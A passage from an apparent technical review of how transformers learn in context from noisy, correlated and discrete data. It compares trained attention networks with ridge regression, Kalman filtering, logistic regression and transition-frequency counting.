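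The other new term adapts the step size. In a simplified two-layer calculation, the effective step is proportional to $1 - c\sum_i r_i^2$, where $r_i$ are the least-squares residuals and $c$ is positive if the learned coefficients have the right sign. The network therefore takes smaller steps on noisier prompts. Smaller steps have a similar effect to a larger penalty, because gradient descent that stops early has not yet fitted the directions in which the data are weakest.

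Two layers are enough in an idealised case with only two possible noise levels and a very long prompt. Suitably scaled inputs make ridge regression multiply the least-squares answer by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second rescales the result, which together multiply the answer by $A + B\sigma^2$ for some constants $A$ and $B$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the correct factors are 0.5 and 0.1, so $A = 0.55$ and $B = -0.05$. The network's factor is linear in $\sigma^2$, so it matches the correct factor only at those two noise levels. At $\sigma = 2$, the network would use 0.35 instead of 0.2, and at $\sigma = 5$ it would use $-0.7$, which has the wrong sign.

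The trained networks showed a milder form of this problem. When trained on two noise levels, seven-layer networks with full matrices were more accurate than diagonal ones at those levels but less accurate at others.

### Comparison with ridge regression

The researchers compared these seven-layer networks with three versions of ridge regression. The first used a single penalty tuned for the whole task. The second estimated the noise in each prompt from the least-squares residuals. The third made the same estimate, then capped it and multiplied it by a constant, with the cap and the constant both tuned for the task. The table shows how much each method's error exceeds that of ridge regression given the true noise level.

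| Noise level $\sigma$ | GD++ | Full linear attention | Single penalty | Estimated noise | Tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Uniform, 0 to 3 | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Uniform, 0 to 7 | 0.530 | 0.057 | 0.530 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Either 1 or 3 | 0.222 | 0.010 | 0.222 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

In all but one of the noisy settings, GD++ ended at the same error as the single penalty, to three decimal places. The argument about linearity predicts this, because GD++ is linear in the labels. Slow convergence does not explain why GD++ did no better, since Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that it can solve least squares about as fast as Newton's method, and in most settings its error stopped falling after three or four layers.

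Full linear attention did much better, and it beat the tuned estimate when the noise varied widely. The simple estimate fits ten weights to 20 examples, which leaves ten degrees of freedom for measuring the noise, so the estimated variance is typically off by about 45 per cent. A network can learn during training which noise levels are common, knowledge that the tuned baseline can use only crudely. The baselines have the advantage of being able to invert matrices. A version of the noise-estimating method that used gradient descent instead needed about 100 iterations.

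In the noiseless case, which serves as a control, all three types of network reached errors of about $10^{-12}$ with seven layers, so the extra terms gave no benefit. The trained networks used these terms when an adaptive method worked better on the data. The in-context objective is then not fixed, because the network in effect sets the penalty from the prompt instead of having it set by the weights. These results are the best of five training runs. The analysis of momentum and rescaling explains what the weights can do more fully than what each trained layer does.

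### Noise that appears only at test time

Training only on clean labels does not push a network to learn a penalty. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer softmax transformers on few-shot prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and noiseless linear labels, then added six kinds of noise to the examples at test time.

When a prompt had about as many examples as dimensions, noise caused large errors in least squares, but the transformer's error kept falling. Least squares divides by the variation in each direction, and with 20 examples in 20 dimensions some directions have very little, so the division amplifies the noise. A network with a fixed number of layers probably cannot fully carry out this division, which would give it some protection from noise without being trained for it.

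For each kind of noise, Cheng and colleagues estimated the largest $\sigma$ at which the transformer still performed about as well as on clean labels. It was 0.45 for Gaussian noise, 1.10 for uniform, 0.39 for exponential, 0.43 for Poisson, 0.23 for multiplicative and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few labels at random. They concluded that transformers perform well under symmetric noise but poorly under multiplicative and salt-and-pepper noise.

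The figures do not support such a neat division. Exponential and Poisson noise are never negative, so they are asymmetric and push labels upwards. Multiplicative noise changes a label in proportion to its size. Labels in this task have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, so a multiplicative $\sigma$ of 0.23 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 1.0. In absolute terms, the transformer tolerated more multiplicative noise than Gaussian noise. At $\sigma = 1$ the multiplicative noise is as large as the labels, so the poor predictions are unsurprising.

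The gap between the thresholds for Gaussian and uniform noise is harder to explain. For any predictor that is linear in the labels, independent noise with mean zero affects the expected squared error only through its variance, so the two thresholds should be about the same. Either the transformer's predictions are not linear in the labels or the thresholds are imprecise.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models with Gaussian label noise of up to $\sigma = 1$. These models did clearly better than models trained without noise when the test noise exceeded about 0.5. On clean prompts, noisy training barely hurt the 12-layer and six-layer models but made a three-layer model noticeably worse.

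A single compromise penalty did much more harm in Vladymyrov and colleagues' task, where the noise was much greater relative to the amount of data. With 100 examples of unit variance, the correct penalty for $\sigma = 1$ shrinks the estimate by about 1 per cent, which does little harm on clean data. With 20 examples and $\sigma = 7$, it shrinks the estimate by about 70 per cent. Training with noise therefore protects the network with little loss of accuracy on clean data when the noise is mild compared with the amount of data, but otherwise the network needs to adapt to the noise level.

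A further test corrupted only a few labels, some of them severely, by adding Poisson noise with magnitudes from 0.1 to 100 to between one and 16 examples. The transformer was more stable than least squares, nearest neighbours and simple averaging. None of those three methods is designed for outliers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the transformer approaches the accuracy of robust regression.

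More recent work has left much of this open. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) includes few-shot regression on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common. But the heavy tails are in the inputs, and the experiment is meant to compare base optimisers, not to identify the algorithm the network learns. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) analyses a transformer that runs several gradient steps on noisy labels. Adding randomness to the steps and averaging over several runs can prevent overfitting, but only if the randomness takes a suitable form. Noise of constant size brings no benefit over plain gradient descent.

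### Noise that drives a sequence

Researchers have studied noise much less in models trained on sequences than in few-shot models. Cole and colleagues say that there is far less theory for dependent data in general. Even recent theory of next-token prediction may not address the problem. *Exact theory of next-token prediction* (An and Huang, 2026) uses independent tokens and a network that recovers the fixed weights of another network, so there is no new rule to infer from each context.

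In one dimension, Cole and colleagues' sequences follow $s_{t+1} = ws_t + \text{noise}$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Without noise, such a sequence would fade to zero. The noise keeps it going and supplies new data about $w$, but it also makes the size of the inputs depend on the rule. Each step keeps a fraction $w^2$ of the variance and adds $\sigma^2$, so the variance settles at

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-w^2}.$$

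After one gradient step from zero in a long context, the forecast is $\eta V$ times the correct value, where $\eta$ is the step size times the context length. For $\sigma = 1$, $V$ is 1.33 when $w = 0.5$ and 5.26 when $w = 0.9$. A step size that gives the correct forecast when $w = 0.5$ therefore gives almost four times the correct value when $w = 0.9$.

This is why Cole and colleagues' limit on one-layer networks holds for any choice of weights. In the form of the layer that they analysed, choosing the weights amounts to choosing two numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the error vanishes only if

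$$c_1w + c_2 = \frac{w(1-w^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

for every possible $w$. A straight line cannot match a cubic curve over a whole interval. If every sequence had the same $w$, there would be only one point to match, and *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* describes weights with which one layer approaches linear regression on such a series as the context grows.

Deeper networks can avoid the limit with only about $\log T$ layers for a sequence of length $T$. Each layer of preconditioning reduces the numerical error by a constant factor, so about $\log T$ layers are enough to bring it down to the statistical error of least squares, which falls as about $1/T$.

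Ridge regression remains the Bayesian answer if $W$ is Gaussian, even though the inputs now depend on $W$. Each element is still Gaussian with mean $Ws_t$ given the element before it, so the probability of the whole sequence is a product of the same terms as in few-shot regression. Unlike in few-shot regression, a noisier sequence needs no more shrinkage than a quieter one once the noise outweighs the starting value. In one dimension, the penalty is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ and the sum of squared inputs is about $T\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$, so $\sigma^2$ cancels in their ratio. The step size of a gradient-based method, however, must fall as $1/\sigma^2$.

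Experiments with driving noise have mostly measured accuracy. Gong and colleagues, for example, found that prediction error fell as sequences got longer, a result that many algorithms could produce.

### Noise in the measurements

Measurement noise creates a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose a network observes $o_t = s_t + r_t$, where $r_t$ is measurement noise with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Regressing each observation on the previous one gives $wV/(V+\sigma_r^2)$ instead of $w$. With $V = 1$ and $\sigma_r^2 = 0.25$, the estimate converges to $0.8w$ as the sequence grows. A good forecaster has to combine several past observations to estimate the hidden state $s_t$.

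The Kalman filter is the standard method for linear systems with known parameters. It keeps an estimate of the state and the uncertainty in that estimate. At each step it moves the estimate forward according to the dynamics, then corrects it by a fraction of the difference between the predicted and actual measurement. In the simplest one-dimensional case, that fraction is $P/(P+\sigma_r^2)$, where $P$ is the current uncertainty, so noisier measurements lead to smaller corrections. If the state never changes, the problem reduces to the regression above and the filter gives the ridge solution.

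In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained 32-layer softmax transformers to predict each measurement from earlier ones, with new dynamics and noise levels for every sequence. The input also included the vector that determines which combination of state components each measurement records. When the prompt also included the dynamics and noise levels, the network's predictions approached the Kalman filter's as the context grew.

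Removing the noise levels from the prompt made little difference. Akram and Vikalo suggest that the network may infer them from the data. However, the variances were all between 0 and 0.025, so assuming a typical value might have worked almost as well. Vladymyrov and colleagues' task is a stricter test because a single assumed value fails badly there.

When Akram and Vikalo also removed the dynamics, the predictions for an eight-dimensional state most resembled those of stochastic gradient descent, which updates its estimate one example at a time and treats the state as fixed. For a two-dimensional state, the same architecture came close to a Kalman filter that had all the missing information. This difference may be due as much to the data as to the network. The context contained at most 40 scalar measurements, while the transition matrix has 64 entries for an eight-dimensional state and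 only four for a two-dimensional one.

### Correlated examples and effective context length

Correlation between inputs matters even when the labels are clean. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, isolated its effect in few-shot regression. Their prompts have $\ell$ examples with $d$-dimensional Gaussian inputs. A matrix $K$ gives the correlation between the inputs at each pair of positions, so $K_{ab}$ is 1 when $a = b$ and 0 for independent inputs at different positions. Their measure of overall correlation is

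$$k_2 = \frac{1}{\ell}\operatorname{tr}(K^2) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2 .$$

This is 1 for independent inputs and increases with the strength and range of the correlations. The noiseless labels have variance 1, and the label noise has variance $\rho$.

For one layer of linear attention and a query that is independent of the examples, they proved that a correlated prompt gives the same error as a shorter prompt of independent examples, with length

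$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell .$$

For example, if $\ell = 100$, $k_2 = 3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, then

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1.5}{3.5}\times100 \approx 43 ,$$

so 100 correlated examples are worth about 43 independent ones. If the correlation falls off exponentially with distance, $k_2 = 3$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between neighbours.

The full proof uses random-matrix theory, but a short calculation gives the same formula. A gradient step estimates the weight vector as $\frac{d}{\ell}\sum_a y_ax_a$. In high dimensions, each coordinate of this estimate has an error variance of about

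$$\frac{d}{\ell}(k_2+\rho).$$

The $\rho$ comes from label noise, and the $k_2$ comes from interference between coordinates. Each label depends on all the coordinates of its input, and these overlap by chance. The overlaps tend to cancel out when inputs are independent, but they recur when inputs are similar. Independent examples have $k_2 = 1$, and setting their variance equal to that of the correlated examples gives the effective length.

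Correlation also matters less when labels are noisy, because the label noise is independent at every position and a near-repeat of an earlier input still helps to average it out. In the example, the formula gives an effective length of 33 without label noise and 75 with $\rho = 5$.

Letey and colleagues checked the formula by training linear and softmax attention models with $d = 32$ and $\ell = 128$. The formula was a good approximation for all of them when the query was independent. But these experiments used $\rho = 0.01$, which reduces the formula to roughly $\ell/k_2$, so they provide little evidence about how noise and correlation interact in trained softmax models.

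The number of examples effectively lost to correlation also depends on the algorithm. Exact least squares on noiseless labels needs only $d$ linearly independent inputs, even if they are correlated. A one-step method relies on chance overlaps between inputs averaging out, so correlation reduces its accuracy in cases where a method with a full preconditioner could remain accurate.

### When the query resembles its context

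In text and most other sequences, the current element is related to recent ones. Letey and colleagues found that correlation between the query and the examples lowers the error, because it gives the network a second source of information. Suppose the query's input has a correlation of 0.7 with the last example's input. Then

$$x_{\text{test}} = 0.7\,x_\ell + \text{an independent part},$$

and since the rule is linear, the query's label is 0.7 times the last label plus an independent part. Without label noise, multiplying the last label by 0.7 removes about half the variance of the answer, with no need to estimate the rule.

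The gain was modest for linear attention but much larger for softmax attention. A layer of linear attention condenses the examples into one summary, such as $\sum_a y_ax_a$, and applies it to every query. It gives more weight to similar inputs, but only in proportion to their similarity. In 32 dimensions, the product of the query with the last input would be around 0.7, while products with unrelated inputs would typically be within about 0.2 of zero. The small weights on unrelated inputs add up over more than 100 examples. If a softmax head multiplies the products by ten before exponentiating them, the last example gets over 1,000 times the weight of an example whose product is zero.

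Softmax attention can therefore concentrate on the examples that resemble the query, which is closer to retrieval, as in an induction head, than to fitting a model. Letey and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap, but they do not yet have a theory of the softmax case. If they are right, correlation with the query can lead training to produce something other than an internal optimiser, because recent labels already contain part of the answer.

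### Where the effective length stops working

The theory describes a limit in which $\ell$ and $d$ grow together while the strength of the correlations stays bounded. If the correlations extend over a fixed fraction of the context, $k_2$ grows in proportion to $\ell$, and a longer prompt adds almost no effective examples. In the extreme case of identical inputs, the formula gives about $1+\rho$ effective examples, however long the prompt.

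In this regime even the average error is a poor guide. The proof relies on certain sums over the prompt settling down to predictable values as the dimensions grow. Letey and colleagues show that this requires

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K^4)}{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)^2} \to 0 .$$

The ratio is $1/\ell$ for independent inputs and 1 for identical ones. For exponentially decaying correlations with range $\xi$, it is roughly $\xi/\ell$. When the ratio does not go to zero, a few shared directions dominate the prompt, and the sums vary randomly from one prompt to another. The proof doesn't cover the intermediate regime, in which the range grows with the context but much more slowly, although simulations still agreed with the formula when $\xi^2$ was small compared with $\ell$.

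A more basic limit is that the inputs in this model are correlated for reasons unrelated to the rule. In a noise-driven sequence, the rule causes the correlation. For the one-dimensional sequences above, the least-squares estimate of $w$ has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{TV} = \frac{1-w^2}{T},$$

so stronger correlation makes the rule easier to estimate. The inputs are also larger, which magnifies any error in $w$ by the same factor, and the extra forecasting error from not knowing $w$ is about $\sigma^2/T$ whatever its value. A network that solves least squares on such a sequence loses no effective examples to correlation.

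## Classification from examples in the prompt

When the examples in a prompt belong to classes, a network can still fit a linear model to them, but squared error is a poor loss because it penalises scores for being too far on the correct side. Logistic regression converts the score to a probability and computes the loss from that. Because the probability is a nonlinear function of the score, every gradient step after the first is harder for attention layers to compute. Most of the research uses few-shot training, and the inputs here are continuous vectors.

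### One logistic step from zero

For labels 0 and 1, logistic regression predicts class 1 with probability

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top x_i), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

The score $w^\top x_i$ is the logit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n (p_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

This looks like the least-squares gradient, except that a probability replaces the linear prediction. With zero weights, every $p_i$ is one half, so the first step gives

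$$w = \eta\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - \tfrac12\big)x_i, \qquad \text{logit for the query} = \eta\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-\tfrac12\big)\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}} .$$

One linear attention head can compute this sum if the tokens code the classes as $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$. Frei and Vardi (2024) point out in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* that logistic and squared loss lead to the same kind of step from zero.

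The losses start to differ at the second step. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and −1, the labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the step size is 0.5. The first step raises $w$ from 0 to 1, which makes the predicted probabilities 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27. The errors shrink from 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.12, 0.27 and −0.27, so the second step raises $w$ by only 0.39.

To take this second step, a network must calculate $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ for every example. Linear attention cannot do this exactly because it only uses sums and products. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs a transformer that takes gradient steps on nonlinear models. One attention layer computes the current predictions, a feed-forward layer turns each prediction and label into a derivative of the loss, and a second attention layer adds up the update.

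In the example, gradient descent increases $w$ without limit, because every positive $w$ classifies all three points correctly and a larger $w$ always lowers the loss. In several dimensions, the weights also grow without limit when a linear boundary separates the classes, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

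### When the first step is enough

Frei and Vardi studied two Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a new $\mu$ for every prompt and labels $\pm1$. They trained a simplified linear attention layer whose output is

$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x_{\text{query}} .$$

The average in brackets approaches $\mu$ in long prompts. If both clouds have covariance $\Lambda$, the correct logit is $2\mu^\top\Lambda^{-1}x_{\text{query}}$, so a single step with $W = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ is enough. As in few-shot regression, this works because all prompts share one covariance matrix. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent on a one-layer transformer reaches the global optimum under certain assumptions. The trained model's predicted probabilities approach the true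 ones as training and test prompts get longer.

Frei and Vardi also proved that a layer trained only on correct labels can tolerate flipped labels at test time. If each label flips with probability $p$ below one half, the average shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$ but still points towards $\mu$.

In some settings the same layer assigns every flipped example its wrong label, yet classifies new points almost as well as possible. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Suppose there are 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, $\mu$ has length 6.45, 20 per cent of labels are flipped, and $W$ and $\Lambda$ are the identity. A new point's score averages about 25 on the correct side, with fluctuations of around 11. A flipped example is itself part of the average, so its score includes an extra term, absent for new points, that adds about 52 in favour of the wrong label.

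In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) often observed benign overfitting when they added noise only to the prompt's labels. When they also corrupted the query labels, benign overfitting persisted in a run with 20 per cent noise and 1,000 dimensions but not in one with 30 per cent noise and 1,500 dimensions. Because the two runs differed in both noise and dimension, the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

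### Normalised gradient descent

Softmax attention can go beyond the first step, and for one loss it does so exactly. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$ with labels $\pm1$, so that a classifier $\theta$ is right about example $i$ when $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive. The exponential loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta^\top z_i}.$$

Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\,z_i .$$

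This is softmax attention with $\theta$ as the query, $-z_i$ as the keys and $z_i$ as the values. The examples that the current classifier handles worst get the most weight.

Zhang and Cao, in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, used this identity to build a transformer that takes one normalised gradient descent step per layer with a single head. They say the approximate construction in *Transformers as Statisticians* needs a number of heads that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for an error of $\epsilon$. Their transformer's steps match those for exponential loss rather than the logistic loss suggested by the paper's title, although the two losses are nearly equal for examples classified correctly by a wide margin.

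Normalisation speeds up convergence because the ordinary gradient shrinks as the classifier improves. In the three-example prompt above, the gradient of the exponential loss falls from 0.34 at $w=1$ to 0.00003 at $w=10$, while the normalised gradient falls only from 1.16 to 1.00. For separable data, $k$ layers bring the direction to within about $(\log n)/k$ of the maximum-margin classifier, whereas ordinary gradient descent converges at the much slower rate of $\log\log k/\log k$.

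The proof about training covers one layer with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, where the number of examples grows at least as fast as $d^2$. The layer was trained to imitate a step of ordinary gradient descent but learned a normalised step. Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may therefore discover algorithms different from the ones they imitate, but the learned step may just be the closest imitation that softmax allows. The starting classifiers were random unit vectors, and in high dimensions the loss at such a vector is nearly always close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each input coordinate. Dividing by a nearly constant loss only changes the step size, and the learned step size exceeds the teacher's by about this factor.

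Zhang and Cao also trained networks that apply a single layer 5, 10 or 20 times, using the true classifier as the target and prompts of 60 examples in 20 dimensions. The weights of the 20-step network had the predicted structure, although no proof covers this case. All their networks output a weight vector, which has a reserved token in the input, and a network trained to predict labels might learn something else.

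### Kernel gradient descent

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained networks to predict labels directly. In their main experiment, each prompt had five random class vectors on the unit sphere in five dimensions, and every input belonged to the class of the nearest vector. The prompt contained 20 examples from each class, 100 in total, so the network could not just choose the most common label.

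Let $y_i$ be a vector with a one in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. A softmax attention layer can produce the class scores

$$c\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\frac{e^{b\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}}}{\sum_j e^{b\,x_j^\top x_{\text{query}}}} ,$$

which a final softmax turns into probabilities. Dragutinović and colleagues derived this formula from a gradient step on the logistic loss. First they replaced the dot product in the linear step with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that decays with squared distance. The step is then linear in a larger space of features but can draw curved boundaries between the original inputs. For unit vectors the squared distance is $2 - 2x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, so the kernel is proportional to the exponential in the numerator. They interpreted the denominator as part of an adaptive step size, which is smaller when many examples lie near the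 query.

After training, the softmax layer's predictions nearly matched those of the formula with its two constants tuned to the task. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute a small gap in ten dimensions to unfinished training. A linear attention layer instead matched one ordinary gradient step.

They also tested the two advantages of softmax separately. A kernel step with a fixed step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher. A larger step would have made it more confident on easy queries but would also have caused confident mistakes on hard ones. Keeping the adaptive step but fixing the kernel width at an unsuitable value helped little.

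The formula is also a vote among the examples, weighted by their similarity to the query. Ordinary gradient descent uses one updated classifier for every query, but here the step size also depends on the query. The experiments support the formula but do not show that "gradient descent" is the best name for it. Some trained layers instead attended to the examples most distant from the query and ruled out their classes.

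Softmax attention can also learn a rule that uses almost none of the examples. In *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, Le, Lok and colleagues (2026) gave a single head random numbers between 0 and 1, each labelled 1 if it was at or below a hidden threshold. They proved that training the head to output the threshold, from suitable starting weights, concentrates its attention on the largest number labelled 1. Apart from an error due to limited training, the error of this estimate falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, while the error of many standard estimates falls only as $1/\sqrt N$.

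### A mean-shift update in deeper networks

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, argue that describing in-context classification as gradient descent is misleading. They trained softmax networks of one, two and five layers, without feed-forward layers, on 64 Gaussian inputs in seven dimensions. Each input's class was whichever of three random directions had the largest dot product with it. The networks were about as accurate as logistic regression, but their weights had little visible structure.

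The researchers therefore trained other networks in which every layer received the input coordinates and class labels in random order, so that the weights could not depend on any particular order. The two kinds of network made nearly the same predictions, but the new weights fell into simple blocks. Keeping two numbers per block matrix gives the update

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\alpha XX^\top + \gamma YY^\top\big), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \alpha'AX, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma'AY .$$

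The rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the examples' inputs and their labels, centred across classes. Softmax acts on each row, and every layer has its own four coefficients. The query follows the same update, but no token attends to it. Lutz and colleagues call this a coupled mean shift, after a clustering method that repeatedly moves points towards an average of their neighbours. This simplified model approximates the original network's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

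With one layer, this is the same as the kernel formula. The query starts without a label, so its attention depends only on the inputs, and its new label is a vote of the examples' labels, weighted by similarity. The accounts differ from the second layer on, when the examples have changed too. Gradient descent replaces labels with residuals, which shrink as the fit improves, whereas an update with positive $\gamma'$ reinforces the labels. Changed inputs alone would not rule out gradient descent, because deep regression networks also change their inputs, as a form of preconditioning.

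An experiment with unlabelled examples gives further evidence. Lutz and colleagues shifted each input slightly towards its class direction, kept eight labelled examples and added up to 120 unlabelled points. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to more than 80 per cent, but the improvement disappeared when they replaced the unlabelled points with random noise. Ordinary gradient descent on the labelled examples would ignore the unlabelled points, although a preconditioned version could use them to estimate the covariance.

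They prove that the correct class's lead grows exponentially with depth if the coefficients are positive, label similarity dominates the attention, and the query has a larger dot product with every example of its own class than with any other example. The random inputs used in training would almost never satisfy the last condition. The theorem explains why the update works on well-separated clusters, but not why training produces it.

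To test label noise, Lutz and colleagues gave each label a 0.3 probability of being replaced by a random incorrect class, then retrained the networks. Accuracy was comparable to that of standard classifiers, and the same weight structure appeared. With three classes, 70 per cent of labels are still correct on average and each wrong class gets 15 per cent, so averaging over many examples tends to favour the right class. The noise level was the same in every prompt, which makes this task easier than the regression task with varying noise.

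In these networks, each example attends to the examples before and after it. With a causal mask, early examples would average over fewer examples, and the update would change from the second layer on.

### Accuracy and confidence

Labels can be uncertain even when the rule is known. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) uses a random unit vector $w$ for each prompt and gives each standard Gaussian input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta w^\top x)$. The correct logit for a query is $\beta G$, where $G = w^\top x_{\text{query}}$. The paper analyses a linear attention layer that outputs a logit $R$ and is trained to minimise the logistic loss over $n = \tau d^2$ prompts. Each prompt has $\alpha_{\text{train}}d$ examples in training and $\alpha_{\text{test}}d$ in testing.

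For large $d$, they predict that

$$R = a_1CG + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{a_2}{2\alpha_{\text{test}}} + (a_2-a_1^2)\,C^2}\,,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, $C$ depends only on $\beta$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ summarise the learned weights. The first term is the signal, which has the correct scale if $a_1C=\beta$. Under the square root, the first part is the error from estimating $w$ from a limited context. The second part measures how far the learned matrix is from a multiple of the identity, the form that the symmetry of the task favours. It comes from having too few training prompts, so a longer test prompt cannot remove it.

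For $\beta=1$, $C$ is about 0.21. With four examples per dimension, the context noise in a network using the ideal matrix at full scale would have almost three times the variance of the signal. Shrinking the scale therefore helps, much as shrinking the estimate does in ridge regression. Half of this noise comes from coding the labels as 0 and 1, because the layer cannot centre them as the logistic step from zero does.

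In this model, longer test prompts always reduce both the loss and the classification error. More training prompts reduce the error in the learned matrix, which falls roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$ in the numerical results. The model produces the exact probabilities only when both the prompt length and the number of training prompts are large.

Better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted classes unchanged but turns a probability of 88 per cent into 98. Rysmakhanov and colleagues found that more training prompts can move the network between underconfidence and overconfidence instead of steadily improving calibration.

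With too few training prompts, unregularised training has no finite solution. In the simplified layer, training is a logistic regression with about $d^2$ weights and one data point per prompt. If some choice of weights classifies every training query correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, as in the three-example prompt. For random query labels, this happens when $\tau$ is below 2, which for $d=64$ means fewer than about 8,300 prompts. A stronger signal or longer training prompts make the labels easier to separate, which raises the critical value of $\tau$. In simulations, the test error rose sharply near the predicted critical value. A ridge penalty restores a finite solution.

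The derivation is heuristic because it neglects some terms without proof, but its predictions closely matched simulations and fully trained linear attention layers. Softmax attention differed in detail, with logits that varied less and a loss that was lower than the linear theory's at $\tau=5$ but higher at $\tau=20$.

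## Discrete token inputs

Text consists of discrete symbols, whereas most of the sequences and prompts so far contained continuous vectors. The simplest way to write a symbol as a vector is a one-hot token, which has a single one and zeros elsewhere. With two symbols, A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). Least squares on such tokens amounts to counting, so it is harder to tell whether a network that predicts them well is running an optimisation algorithm.

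### Least squares becomes a table of frequencies

For tokens $s_1, \dots, s_t$, least squares chooses

$$\hat\Phi = \Big(\sum_i s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i s_is_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

If the tokens are one-hot, $s_{i+1}s_i^\top$ is a matrix with a single one, in the row of the later token and the column of the earlier one. Adding these matrices therefore counts transitions. Write $C_{ab}$ for the number of times that $a$ follows $b$. The second sum is a diagonal matrix, whose entry $n_b$ is the number of times that $b$ appears with a successor. Inverting it means dividing by those counts, so

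$$\hat\Phi_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{n_b}.$$

The fitted matrix is the table of observed transition frequencies. In the sequence A B A A B A, B follows A twice and A follows A once, while A follows B both times. Least squares therefore assigns probabilities of 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B after an A, and a probability of 1 to A after a B.

One gradient step from zero gives $\Phi = \eta C$, which scales the counts by the step size but does not divide them by $n_b$. With $\eta = 1/5$, the outputs after A are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and the outputs after B are 0.4 for A and 0 for B. The outputs after token $b$ sum to $\eta n_b$, so they grow with the number of times $b$ has occurred. They still rank the possible next tokens correctly, but if every transition had occurred ten times as often, the output for B after A would be 4, which cannot be a probability.

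The starting point matters too. With $k$ symbols, suppose that gradient descent starts from equal probabilities of $1/k$. One step then gives

$$\Phi_{ab} = \frac1k + \eta\Big(C_{ab} - \frac{n_b}{k}\Big).$$

The corrections sum to zero over $a$, so the outputs sum to one for any step size, but individual outputs can fall below 0 or above 1. If B had occurred ten times, always followed by A, a step size of 1/5 would give A a "probability" of 1.5.

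The best prediction depends on how the transition tables vary between sequences. If every possible set of next-token probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian prediction is $(C_{ab}+1)/(n_b+k)$, which is the result of adding one imaginary observation of each transition. A little algebra turns this into

$$\frac{C_{ab}+1}{n_b+k} = \frac1k + \frac{1}{n_b+k}\Big(C_{ab}-\frac{n_b}{k}\Big).$$

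This is one gradient step from equal probabilities, with a step size that shrinks as the current token becomes more common. It is also ridge regression with a penalty of $k$ that pulls the estimates towards $1/k$ instead of zero. The table compares the four methods on the sequence A B A A B A.

| Transition | Count | Least squares | One step from zero | One step from equal probabilities | Bayesian |
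|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A to B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B to A | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The predictions after A agree in the last two columns because A has three successors and $1/(3+2)$ happens to be 1/5. After B, the right step size would be 1/4, but one layer of linear attention has a fixed step size and cannot adjust it.

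Transition frequencies also maximise the probability of the observed sequence under a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. The same frequency table therefore minimises both squared error and the usual logarithmic loss. If a network outputs this table, we can't tell which of the two was its in-context objective, or whether it had one.

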